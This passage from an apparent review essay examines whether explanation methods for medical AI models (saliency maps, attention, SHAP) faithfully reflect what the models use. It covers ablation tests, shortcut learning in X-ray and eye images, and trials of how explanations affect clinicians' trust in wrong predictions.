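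Suppose a model's original prediction of ejection fraction (*EF*<sub>0</sub>) is 60%. The prediction changes to 48% with the ventricle replaced (*EF*<sub>abl</sub>) and 62% with the control region replaced (*EF*<sub>ctl</sub>). The corrected effect is 12 − 2 = 10 points, and replacing the ventricle changes the prediction six times as much as replacing the control region. If the prediction with the ventricle replaced were 56%, the corrected effect would be only 2 points and the ratio would be two. The actual average ratios were six for the convolutional network and two for the transformer.

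| | Transformer, adults | Convolutional network, adults | Convolutional network, children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the ventricle, relative to chance | 3.55 | 4.20 | 4.71 |
| Effect of replacing the ventricle, relative to the control | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Videos in which neither the ventricle nor the highlighted region mattered | 62% | 13% | 17% |
| Overlap in those videos, relative to chance | 3.39 | 2.42 | 2.42 |
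| How well overlap predicted dependence (AUC) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The last row shows how well a high overlap identifies the videos in which the model depended most on the ventricle. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen video with strong dependence has a higher overlap than a randomly chosen video without it. For the transformer this was 0.52, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its maps overlapped the ventricle almost as much in videos where replacing the ventricle made no real difference (3.39 times chance) as they did overall (3.55).

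A map might miss the tracing because the model uses something else, which the map correctly highlights. Han and Kim checked this by also replacing the highlighted cells outside the ventricle. The transformer depended on those cells but not on the ventricle in only 3.3% of its videos, and the convolutional network did so in 4.8%. They also repeated the replacements with new random pixels and control regions, and the reliability of the corrected effect was between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1.

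This is strong evidence that overlap is a poor measure of dependence, but the paper overstates the contrast by comparing an 18% difference in overlap with a threefold difference in dependence. The two scales are not comparable, because a perfect overlap would be only about six times chance, while the ratio for dependence has no upper limit. The paper also reports the transformer's overlap as 3.55 times chance, but its three training runs had overlaps of 0.46, 0.52 and 0.51, which average about 3.0 times the stated chance level of 0.164. Unless chance was lower for the transformer's maps, the difference in overlap was closer to 39%.

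The two models also had different explanation methods, Grad-CAM for the convolutional network and an attention-based method for the transformer, so the lower area under the curve could come from the method, the model or both. This lower figure varied much less across training runs than overlap did, which Han and Kim count as an advantage, but all three runs scored between 0.51 and 0.52, and scores that stay near chance naturally vary little.

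The replacement method may exaggerate how much both models depend on the ventricle. Blood looks dark on ultrasound, and the replacement pixels come from the brighter tissue around it, so filling the ventricle probably changes the image more than replacing one patch of tissue with another. This makes it more surprising that the transformer's output hardly changed in 62% of videos. Han and Kim point out that a model could also infer the ventricle's size from the surrounding muscle, which they left in place.

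### When ablation misses what the model uses

Han and Kim also tried replacing the ventricle in just two frames, the only ones that the expert had traced. The transformer's prediction moved by an average of 1.73 percentage points, compared with 1.82 for the control region. In 95% of videos, neither replacement mattered. Taken alone, this result would suggest that the model ignores the ventricle.

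The model received 32 frames, so replacing the ventricle in two of them left it visible in the other 30. When Han and Kim replaced it in every frame, the prediction changed twice as much as it did for the control region.

Redundant channels cause the same problem. Suppose an alarm sounds if either the heart rate from the ECG or the pulse rate from a finger clip is above 130, and a patient has 140 on both. Removing either channel leaves the alarm on, so each looks unused, even though removing both turns the alarm off.

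Delaunay tested this with more than one code word. Some rules required only one of the words to be in the note, so the others were redundant, while another rule required two words together. The table shows the share of the code words that each method ranked at the top.

| Rule for "immediate" | Removing one word at a time | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Either of two | 71% | 89% | 100% |
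| Any of three | 64% | 57% | 100% |
| Both of two | 100% | 98% | 100% |

SHAP did best on the redundant code words because it also tests each word when the other code words are already missing. Removing one word at a time did worse here, although it had been the best method for finding clinical signs in the emergency descriptions.

SHAP scores alone do not show that two inputs are redundant. If a model needs either of two channels, each gets half the credit, and if it needs both, each still gets half. An interaction score separates the two cases:

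$$I=v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$$

As before, *v* is the output when only the listed inputs are present. For the alarm that either channel can trigger, *I* = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. For an alarm that needs both channels, *I* = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. A negative score is a sign that removing the inputs one at a time will understate their importance.

When a model's output is near 100%, the change in probability can understate the effect of removing a feature. In Delaunay's example, removing one of two redundant signs lowers the probability from 98.9% to 94.3%, which seems small. On the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the same change is a drop from 4.5 to 2.8, more than a third. Interaction scores based on probabilities identified the either-of-two rule in 82% of tests, while those based on log-odds identified it in all of them.

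Checking every pair soon takes a lot of computation. The 231 variables in Yadav and Subbian's intensive care model form 26,565 pairs, even before counting the different recording times. When Yadav and Subbian removed single readings from those records, the maps looked like random noise, possibly in part because the reading five minutes earlier could stand in for the missing one. The EEG study that masked one channel at a time has the same weakness, since neighbouring electrodes record much the same signal. It seems better to remove related measurements together, and clinicians are well placed to choose the groups.

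### Why two studies of attention disagree

*When Attention Fails* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) concludes that attention is unreliable for clinical decisions. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that attention is an efficient and faithful tool when used properly. Both studies used patient records over time and included predictions of death, but they tested different things.

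| | Yadav and Subbian | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Attention weights | Attention weights combined with gradients |
| Networks | 1,000 versions of one design, each with a different random start | Separately trained networks of three designs for three tasks |
| Test | Do the networks give the same patient's readings similar weights? | Does removing the highlighted features change that network's prediction? |
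| Result | The weights were inconsistent | The highlighted features mattered more than random ones in all six comparisons |

The gradient matters because an attention weight shows how much of a reading passes to the next step, not whether that step affects the prediction. Suppose a network gives a blood pressure reading an attention weight of 0.7 and a lactate reading 0.3. The prediction changes by 0.1 per unit of attention to blood pressure and by 2 per unit of attention to lactate. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.07 for blood pressure and 0.6 for lactate, so the combined score ranks lactate first even though blood pressure has the higher attention weight.

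The tests also measure different things. Retrained networks, like the 50 breast cancer models, may rely on different inputs, in which case faithful explanations of them should differ. The inconsistency across the 1,000 networks therefore does not show that the weights misdescribed any one of them. To find out whether they did, researchers would have to remove the highlighted readings from each network's input and see whether its prediction changed. But the inconsistency would still matter to a doctor if retraining the hospital's model changed which readings it highlighted.

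Fan and colleagues' result is narrower than their conclusion. They did not include plain attention weights in the comparison, so they give no reason to trust the coloured highlighting that many systems display. The combined method was about 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients and beat it in four of six pairings of network and task, but chance alone would produce at least four wins about a third of the time. Its advantage over random rankings is more convincing, because it beat them in all six pairings. LIME and DeepLIFT each did worse than random rankings in three of nine pairings.

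*An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) reports that attention substantially improved networks that process clinical notes on five prediction tasks, but that treating the attention weights as explanations was unwarranted. A simple preliminary check, included in *Attention is not not Explanation*, is to train the same network with equal weights on every word. If it predicts just as well, the task did not need the learned weights, and they are a poor guide to how the model makes its predictions.

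*Is Attention Interpretation?*, from 2022, describes tests on artificial datasets in which the researchers knew which items mattered. Attention often highlighted the right items, but some models classified well while their attention highlighted others. The paper proposes combining several networks. This might also reduce the inconsistency that Yadav and Subbian found, but the explanation would then apply to the whole group of networks, so the hospital would have to use the whole group for its predictions too.

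It is easy to slip back into judging attention weights by whether they look right. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models*, a 2026 review, warns that a high attention weight on a moment in an EEG does not mean that this moment caused the prediction. It then credits attention with "genuine interpretability", partly because one model gave more weight to slow brain waves when it predicted deeper anaesthesia, as physiology would suggest. This match makes the explanation plausible, but it does not show that the slow waves caused the prediction.

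### Faithful maps of inaccurate models

In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography*, Chen and Nordling (2026) tested whether a faithful explanation, or one that highlights the right place, means that the prediction is probably right. They used models that estimate a person's pulse from tiny colour changes in a video of their face. They trained a separate model for each of eight conditions, such as sitting still, speaking and cycling, and tested each on 12 people who were not in its training data. They also analysed results from a public dataset.

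They scored each saliency map for plausibility by calculating how much of its relevance fell on facial skin. For faithfulness, they sorted the map into eight equal groups of pixels, masked one group at a time and measured how much the predicted pulse wave changed. They then compared every pair of groups:

$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}}{\sum_{i<j}|w_{ij}|}$$

The size of *w*<sub>ij</sub> is the difference in relevance between the two groups. *w*<sub>ij</sub> is positive if masking the more relevant group changed the wave at least as much as masking the other, and negative otherwise. Suppose three groups have relevance 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and masking them changes the wave by 5, 1 and 2 units. The last two are in the wrong order because masking the less relevant one changed the wave more, so *F* = (0.3 + 0.5 − 0.2) ÷ 1.0 = 0.6. *F* ranges from −1 for a completely reversed order to 1 for a perfect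 one.

The best of the four explanation methods, Beyond Intuition, combines attention with gradients. These are some of its median scores:

| Condition | Average heart-rate error (beats per minute) | Share of relevance on skin | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting still, medium light | 2.0 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Speaking, medium light | 8.9 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Cycling, medium light | 16.1 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
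| Sitting still, dim light | 6.2 | 0.18 | −0.18 |

The heart-rate error was eight times as large when people cycled as when they sat still in the same light, but the faithfulness scores were almost the same. A faithful map shows what the model used, even if the model used it badly, so the similar scores aren't a fault in the measure. The model could also concentrate on the face, as it should, and still fail because movement had obscured the pulse.

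The scores did not identify the bad readings within a condition either. Chen and Nordling split the videos into clips of about five seconds and calculated 252 correlations, most of them between a map's score and the accuracy of the pulse estimate. They calculated each correlation per person, then averaged across people. Of the 252, 186 had an absolute value below 0.10, and 28 were statistically significant, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

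Pooling everyone's clips would have given a very different result, with 146 significant correlations. For people sitting still in medium light, the pooled correlation between skin coverage and pulse-wave accuracy was −0.41, while the correlations within each person ranged from −0.16 to 0.13. People differ in skin tone and face shape, and each contributes many clips. Someone whose pulse is hard to see and whose maps happen to cover a lot of skin can therefore create a pooled correlation that doesn't help us judge which of their clips to trust.

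The study had only 12 test participants per condition, and as few as three in the faithfulness analysis for cycling, so it could have missed modest relationships. But it would probably have detected a relationship strong enough for the score to reliably warn a nurse about a bad reading.

In dim light, skin coverage and faithfulness both fell sharply. Chen and Nordling infer that the model did not concentrate on the skin then. The low faithfulness score makes this inference uncertain, because masking the regions the map ranked highest often changed the pulse wave less than masking the others. The model may still have been using the skin while the map highlighted other regions.

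## When the explanation and the clinician disagree, which one is wrong?

Suppose a sepsis model rates a patient as high-risk, and the explanation lists an unusually steady heartbeat as the main reason. The doctor agrees that the patient is in danger, but because of high lactate and low blood pressure. The disagreement has at least four possible causes, and each can be checked.

| Cause | What it would mean here | Observation that would identify it |
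|---|---|---|
| The explanation is unfaithful | The model uses heart rate, and a fast heartbeat also tends to be a steady one | Changing the steadiness alone hardly moves the prediction |
| The model uses a shortcut | One ward's monitors smooth the trace, and that ward takes the sickest patients | Changing the steadiness moves the prediction, but steadiness does not predict sepsis among patients on the same type of monitor |
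| The model uses a real signal that clinicians overlook | The heartbeat becomes steadier before sepsis is obvious | Changing the steadiness moves the prediction, and steadiness predicts sepsis on any monitor |
| The clinician misreports what they use | The doctor reacts to a flat-looking trace without realising it | The doctor's ratings follow the steadiness when it varies from case to case |

Ablation can show whether the explanation is unfaithful, but it cannot distinguish a shortcut from a real signal, because the model uses both. Testing the model at another hospital helps, but some shortcuts work in many hospitals. Chest drains, for example, are associated with pneumothorax almost everywhere. A real signal can also fail at a new hospital because the equipment is different. A more informative test uses patients in whom the suspected shortcut and the disease do not occur together, such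 as people with a pneumothorax and no drain.

Finding one cause does not rule out the others. A model may use a shortcut while the doctor gives an inaccurate account of their own reasons.

### Hiding the part that clinicians read

In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) hid the clinically relevant part of medical images and measured how well a model still performed. They used 93,203 chest X-rays and five findings, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). They trained the same type of network on five versions of the X-rays. One version was the full image. Two had the lungs blacked out, either along their outline or with a rectangle that also covered most of the area between them. The other two kept only the lungs or only the area inside the rectangle.

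The networks did well on all five versions, with areas under the curve between 0.85 and 0.93 for effusion. For pneumonia, the lowest was 0.74, from networks trained only on films with the rectangle blacked out. Some of this success may come from simple facts about the patient and the X-ray. A logistic regression given only the patient's year of birth, sex and the direction of the X-ray scored 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.77 for an enlarged heart, and a network could probably estimate all three inputs from the shoulders and the edges of the film.

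Networks trained on films without lungs show that the rest of the film contains useful information, but not that a network trained on full films uses it. Sourget and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on full films. For every finding, these networks did better on films without lungs than on films with only the lungs. With only the lungs visible, they performed near or below chance for effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung).

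This comparison probably understates how much the networks used the lungs. Blacking out the lungs along their outline leaves their shape visible, and fluid can change that shape. A film with only the lungs also looks much less like the films the networks were trained on. The network's internal representation of the full film had a similarity of 0.90 (out of a maximum of 1) to that of the version without lungs, and 0.76 to that of the version with only the lungs. Some of the poor performance on lung-only films may therefore be due to how unfamiliar those images were.

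A radiology resident with five years' experience also read 75 of the images. Those with the lungs or the rectangle hidden contained 35 examples of the findings, and the resident identified two, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. This suggests the networks were using something radiologists do not. However, the paper gives no comparable score for the resident on full images, which were also difficult to read without other information about the patient.

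It is still unclear whether the networks used shortcuts or real signs. When Sourget and colleagues tested them on full films from another collection, the networks trained with the rectangle hidden scored only 0.52 to 0.58, as would be expected if they had learned shortcuts specific to the original data. But networks trained on only the lungs did about as badly, at 0.53 to 0.60, and neither group had been trained on full films, which could also explain the low scores.

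A model can also detect disease from real signs outside the region clinicians usually examine. Sourget and colleagues cite an earlier study in which networks still detected glaucoma, an eye disease that damages the optic nerve, after researchers removed the optic disc from the photographs. The disc is where the nerve leaves the eye. Glaucoma also thins the nerve fibre layer around the disc, so the networks may have been detecting real damage there.

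### The right place for the wrong reason

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Specialists look for glaucoma partly by comparing the optic disc with the cup, the hollow at its centre. A cup that is large relative to the disc is a warning sign, but a large disc alone is not.

| Version used for training and testing | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
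| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Full photograph | 0.68 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |
| Disc hidden | 0.58 |
| Rectangle around the disc hidden | 0.44 |

The networks did poorly when the disc was hidden, and SHAP highlighted the disc, so a specialist might reasonably conclude that the model was using it correctly. SHAP also highlighted the edges of the photograph, where the three cameras in the dataset left different marks.

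The researchers then enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in photographs of eyes with glaucoma. For the network trained on discs alone, even the smallest enlargement raised the area under the curve to 1.0. The network apparently treated a larger visible area as evidence of glaucoma. The enlargement also revealed a rim of tissue that was missing from the network's training images, so size may not fully explain the result. Still, the SHAP map could not show whether the network was comparing the cup with the disc or just measuring the disc.

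The specialists may also be partly wrong about their own reasons. Sourget and colleagues cite evidence that clinicians tend to mistake large healthy discs for glaucoma and to miss the disease in small ones. Five experts labelled the photographs, so the network could have learned these errors from their labels. A specialist who says "I use the cup-to-disc ratio" may also be responding to the size of the disc, much as the Plymouth doctors named risk factors that hardly affected their prescribing. Researchers could test this by asking specialists to judge pictures in which the disc size varies but the ratio stays constant.

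### Odd explanations without a removal test

The earlier example of a priest's visit comes from Deasy, Liò and Ercole's *Dynamic survival prediction in intensive care units from heterogeneous time series* (2020). They gave their model every chart entry, laboratory result and fluid output from about 21,000 intensive care stays, without selecting variables by hand. After 48 hours of data, it predicted death in hospital with an area under the curve of 0.85. They report that a priest's visit was highly indicative of death, as were instructions about resuscitation and an entry assigning consent to a relative.

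Abgrall and colleagues use the visit to show how an explanation can expose a harmful correlation. But Deasy and colleagues do not quantify the visit's effect on the predictions or describe removing it. Their evidence seems to be the model's own ranking, which is based on the learned weight of each entry in an hourly average. A version of the model with plain averages did about as well, which suggests that the learned weights are a poor guide to what mattered. In one patient's thirteenth hour, which had only six entries, the model gave more weight to the name of the hospital service and the entry "no known drug allergies" than to the others, for no clear reason.

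Priests do visit dying patients, so the link between their visits and death in the records is probably real. Researchers could test whether the model used it by deleting the visits and recalculating the risks. If the risks fell, the model would partly be repeating what the staff and family already believed. It might then look accurate on old records but give very little new warning.

Ouyang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble Deep Learning Models for Early Detection of Meningitis in ICU*, report an even stranger leading variable, coronary atherosclerosis, which is a narrowing of the heart's arteries. Their model detects meningitis, an inflammation of the membranes around the brain, from a patient's sex and thousands of possible diagnosis codes. SHAP ranked coronary atherosclerosis first, with an average effect of 4.6 percentage points on the predicted probability. Obstructive hydrocephalus,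 a build-up of fluid in the brain that meningitis can cause, ranked sixth.

The ranking uses the size of each score but not its sign, so it does not show whether atherosclerosis raised or lowered the predicted risk of meningitis. It may well have lowered it. The model did not have age as an input, and the data seem to include newborns, since another of the leading codes was for newborn septicaemia. A code for atherosclerosis may therefore have marked the patient as an older adult with heart disease, who was less likely to have meningitis.

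The researchers may also have created a shortcut when they prepared the data. For patients with meningitis, they kept only the codes recorded before the meningitis diagnosis, but they describe no such cut-off for the other patients. Suppose 20% of each group had a code for atherosclerosis, and the cut-off removed it from half of the meningitis records that contained it. The code would then appear in 10% of meningitis records and 20% of the others, and the model could use its absence to predict meningitis.

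The model's area under the curve was 0.93 on patients from the original database but only 0.69 on patients from other hospitals. We would expect this drop if the model relied on a shortcut, but differences in how hospitals assign codes could also explain it. A random forest, one of the ensemble's three models, also ranked atherosclerosis first, but this ranking is another attribution and the forest dominates the ensemble's output. Removing the atherosclerosis code from individual records would show whether the model uses it. Comparing how common the code is in the two groups before the cut-off would help show why.

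In *Predicting Future Organ Dysfunction in ICU Patients Using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, Albouq and Aslam (2026) trained a network to use trends across three days of measurements to predict the next day's SOFA score, which rates failure across six organ systems on a single scale from 0 to 24. SHAP assigned almost all the importance to the latest day. The intensive care staff in Toronto wanted to know what had changed in a patient, so they would probably find this explanation odd.

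In this case, the explanation may well be right. Predicting that tomorrow's score will equal today's accounted for 70.7% of the variation in the scores, and the network accounted for 71.5% on the same test data. The network's average error was slightly larger, at 1.46 points compared with 1.40. The network barely improves on copying today's score, so it probably gets little from the two earlier days.

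The network also caught only 19 of the 733 times when the score rose by at least 2 points. Albouq and Aslam connect its failure to anticipate sudden changes with its focus on the latest day, but the missed rises are weaker evidence of that focus. Most patients were stable, so even a model that used trends would usually predict a small change. Albouq and Aslam did not alter the data from earlier days and measure the effect on the predictions. Replacing those data with copies of the latest day would remove the trend, and if the predictions hardly changed, the SHAP result would be much more convincing.

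For the priest and meningitis models, the only direct evidence of what the model used is an attribution. The organ-failure model has indirect support because it resembles a simple forecast. A clinician has good reason to question all three explanations, but none of the papers proves that its model used the variable, or the day, that ranked highest.

### A sign that pathologists were not using

The best-documented example of a model finding a valid sign that clinicians had overlooked comes from bowel cancer. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021) describes a model that predicts survival from microscope slides of tumours. The researchers grouped small patches of the slides by appearance. One group, called the tumour adipose feature, showed tumour cells in fat. It had the highest predicted risk of any group and was closely associated with the model's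 predicted risk for the whole case.

This shows what accompanied high predictions, but not what caused them. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* later provided more important evidence, reporting that pathologists learned to score the feature themselves and that it still predicted patient outcomes. Their scores are evidence that the feature is a real prognostic sign, even if the original explanation misdescribed the model. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* reports that a separate model for predicting spread to the lymph nodes also picked out inflamed fat with occasional tumour cells.

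Pathologists had described a very similar sign independently of the model, in which tumour cells touch fat cells with no supporting tissue between them. The 2021 paper also notes that the model's feature resembles an irregular tumour edge, so the model may have found a new form of a partly familiar sign. The evidence is limited because the 2021 study could not fully account for differences in treatment, and *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a 2026 meta-analysis of the pathologists' sign, found only retrospective studies.

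Even so, the two lines of research support each other, and pathologists did not routinely use the sign when the model found it. If researchers had scored the model's explanations against the features pathologists used at the time, highlighting the fat would have counted as a mistake.

### Should explanations agree with clinicians at all?

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) responds to critics of post hoc explanations, which software produces after a model has made its prediction. One critic, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, argues that a completely faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, so nobody would need the model. Any simpler explanation must therefore, in her view, be wrong somewhere. She recommends using models simple enough to understand directly.

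Babic and colleagues call the explanations rationalisations that give users only a false sense of understanding. One piece of evidence is a 2018 study, which found that explanation methods could produce reassuring results even for untrained models.

Ghassemi and colleagues point out that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that a doctor should accept the output. They recommend thorough validation, including tests on patients from other hospitals, as a more direct way to establish that a model is safe. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive explanation may increase trust without helping clinicians tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

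Rudin seems to claim more than her argument proves. An explanation can leave out most of a model's calculation and still be true. When Delaunay's language models classified a note as immediate because it contained the word "velvet", an explanation naming only that word would have been accurate. A longer description would have been more complete, but a doctor would not have needed it to see the problem.

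The case for validation is much stronger. A hospital that wants to know how often a meningitis alert is right should count correct and incorrect alerts, not ask whether the listed reasons sound medical. But validation can also miss a shortcut if the test patients come from the same data as the training patients. The meningitis model, for example, looked excellent on its original database. An odd explanation would have given researchers a reason to check their data preparation, even if SHAP had exaggerated the importance of atherosclerosis. Explanations can therefore suggest what to validate but cannot replace validation.

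Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations are approximations, but argue that human experts' explanations also often differ from the process that produced their judgments, and that we rely on them anyway. The studies of doctors' cue weights support this comparison, but they are as good a reason to be cautious about doctors' accounts as to be lenient about software's. Unlike a ranked list of features, a doctor can also answer follow-up questions and take responsibility for the decision.

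Hatherley and colleagues also argue that an explanation can help justify a decision without reproducing the model's reasons. Their example is a manager who rejects a proposal because there is no budget, although the manager's real concern is how it would affect their own job. The lack of money is still a good reason to reject the proposal. But they acknowledge the problem that the manager would still say no if the money became available.

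A plausible but unfaithful explanation would cause the same problem for a doctor. The earlier model responds only to whether the patient is being observed hourly, but its explanation might list high lactate. High lactate may be an excellent reason to treat the patient. If treatment then lowers the lactate and the risk score stays the same, the doctor may think the patient is not improving, when the score is high only because the nurses are still checking every hour.

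The defence is more convincing when it concerns specific uses. Hatherley and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change, and in which heat maps improved radiologists' accuracy. They also suggest combining explanations with information about how developers designed and tested the model, and they reject the idea that any one method could solve every problem with opaque models. Their argument supports using an explanation where it demonstrably helps, but one heat map's success with radiologists is little evidence that a ranked list will help in intensive care.

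### When alerts are right but explanations differ

Clinicians may care less than researchers do about disagreements between explanations. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes and included two patient cases from a model that warns of deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For each case, the clinicians saw the top three factors according to two explanation methods.

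In one case, the first method's leading factor was the vital sign that later triggered the hospital's alert, but the second method did not list it. In the other case, both methods listed the trigger but ranked it differently. The clinicians were not very concerned about these differences as long as the alerts were accurate. They saw an alert as a prompt to examine the patient, and three pointed out that different explanations could lead to the same decision. Six said they would trust accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

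These numbers are counts of people who raised a point in an open conversation, so the others did not necessarily disagree. The more serious limitation is that the model's prediction was correct in both cases. At the bedside, a nurse does not yet know whether an alert is correct and may use the explanation to decide. The interviews therefore do not show that clinicians would ignore conflicting explanations of a false alarm, or that doing so would be safe.

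Their tolerance also had limits. Twelve of the 14 linked trust to how well the system matched their own thinking, and three said that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. One senior doctor preferred the second method because "it fits with my ground truth". Rahman does not say which case the doctor was discussing, but in one case this was the method that missed the trigger. However, listing the trigger does not make an explanation faithful.

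### Choosing a method because it looks familiar

If clinicians trust explanations that match their own reasoning, developers have an incentive to try several explanation methods and keep the one clinicians like best. This can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. For example, if a pneumothorax model responds to chest drains, one method might produce a sharp map of the drain and another a blurred map that also covers the trapped air. Radiologists would probably prefer the blurred map, so the developer would discard the one that revealed the problem.

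A familiar-looking explanation is weaker evidence that a model is sound if the developer tried several explanation methods and showed only the most familiar result. Suppose half of all models are sound and half rely on a shortcut, and any one method gives a familiar-looking explanation for 90% of the sound models and 20% of the others. With a single method, a familiar explanation raises the chance that the model is sound from 50% to 82%. If the developer picks from five methods, the chance is only 60%, because at least one method will give a familiar explanation for nearly all the sound models, but also for 67% of those that use a shortcut (1 − 0.8⁵). This assumes that the methods make independent mistakes. Related methods would add less risk, but the clinician would still need to know how many the developer had tried.

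In the ECG results, two versions of LRP gave very different maps of the same ischemia network, so a developer could choose which one to show. A cardiologist would naturally prefer the map that highlighted the ST segment, but if the network had been using another part of the heartbeat, choosing that map would have hidden this.

The same preference could cause developers to miss a useful discovery. A developer who showed pathologists several explanations of the bowel cancer model might have discarded the one that highlighted fat because it looked like an error. Clinicians cannot learn a new sign from explanations that always match their expectations, and they have no reason to check whether the model is using a shortcut.

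It is safer to choose the explanation method before clinicians see any results, by testing methods on cases where researchers already know what the model relies on. Sourget and colleagues chose SHAP partly because an earlier comparison found it worked better than gradient-based methods on medical images containing shortcuts. That was a better reason than familiarity, but they still could not tell from SHAP whether the glaucoma network was using the cup or only the size of the disc.

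## Do clinicians notice a wrong explanation, and does it change their decisions?

The doctors and nurses Rahman interviewed were not very concerned about conflicting explanations, but every alert they saw was correct. To find out how clinicians respond to mistakes, researchers have to show them some and record their decisions. Researchers do this in three main ways, each suited to a different question.

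| What clinicians see | What it can show |
|---|---|
| A wrong prediction with its explanation | Whether the explanation helps them reject the prediction |
| A right prediction with a wrong explanation | Whether the explanation puts them off a good prediction |
| The same predictions with and without explanations | Whether explanations help overall |

Some wrong explanations are also easier to notice than others. Suppose a sepsis model's explanation lists high lactate as a reason for its prediction. If the patient's lactate is normal, a doctor can find the mistake by checking the chart. If the explanation instead lists normal blood pressure as raising the risk, medical knowledge is enough to make the doctor suspicious. But if the lactate is high and the model never used it, nothing on the screen shows the mistake. None of the experiments below tests whether clinicians can spot a plausible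 explanation that misdescribes the model.

### Wrong predictions

Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) ran a randomised trial in which US hospital clinicians diagnosed written cases of acute respiratory failure with a model's help. For some cases, the researchers deliberately biased the model. One version rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat map highlighted signs of age, such as thin bones. The biased predictions made clinicians less accurate, and adding the heat maps did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. In principle the maps exposed the bias, but a highlighted area over the ribs also covers the lungs, so a clinician could have taken it as evidence of pneumonia.

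*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with written explanations. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays, deciding for each one whether a finding suggested by a model, such as pneumonia, was present. Equal numbers of suggestions came with no explanation, a heat map, a short text, or both a heat map and text. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

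Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. A wrong suggestion can come with a highly rated explanation. For example, a text might accurately describe a hazy area in the right lung but attribute it to bleeding when the cause is pneumonia. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the middle rating, which gives four combinations:

| | Poorly rated explanation | Highly rated explanation |
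|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestion | Can reveal the error | Can mislead |
| Right suggestion | Can confuse | Can convince |

When the suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone. Highly rated texts misled participants the most, making them 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong suggestion than when they had no explanation. Accurate details about the image seem to have made the wrong conclusion more believable.

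### Does expertise protect against wrong predictions?

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) reports two experiments. In one, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model that can analyse images. The table shows how the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

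| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With a written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanation made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, it raised scores by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered them by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the written explanation would help overall whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. That benefit would depend on the model's accuracy and would not show that people had learned to tell good advice from bad. The overall differences between the four groups were not statistically significant.

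In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task, naming the disease in each of 12 photographs. Without the AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any of the explanations. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians were resilient to the AI's mistakes.

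This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because accuracy that starts at 11.5% cannot fall much. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis shows no loss of accuracy. The physicians' final accuracy was also only about 33%, compared with about 79% for the AI, so they must have disregarded many correct suggestions. They may have resisted the AI in general instead of recognising its mistakes.

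Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who gave correct answers only when the AI was right. This measure has the same problem. If the AI is wrong about two photographs, a physician who ignores it and has an 11.5% chance of being right on each will miss both 78% of the time, and so will look deferential. To check whether the task's difficulty explained the physicians' results, the researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 points higher among students. This is some evidence that experience helps, but students who knew less dermatology would also have missed more of these photographs without any AI.

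When people saw the AI's advice may matter too. Half of the participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion, and the other half saw the suggestion from the start. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI came first. Each group had only about 19 physicians, because they were split across eight combinations of explanation and timing, so the difference is roughly four people. Timing deserves a larger study because doctors often get a hospital alert before they have seen the patient.

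### Right predictions with wrong explanations

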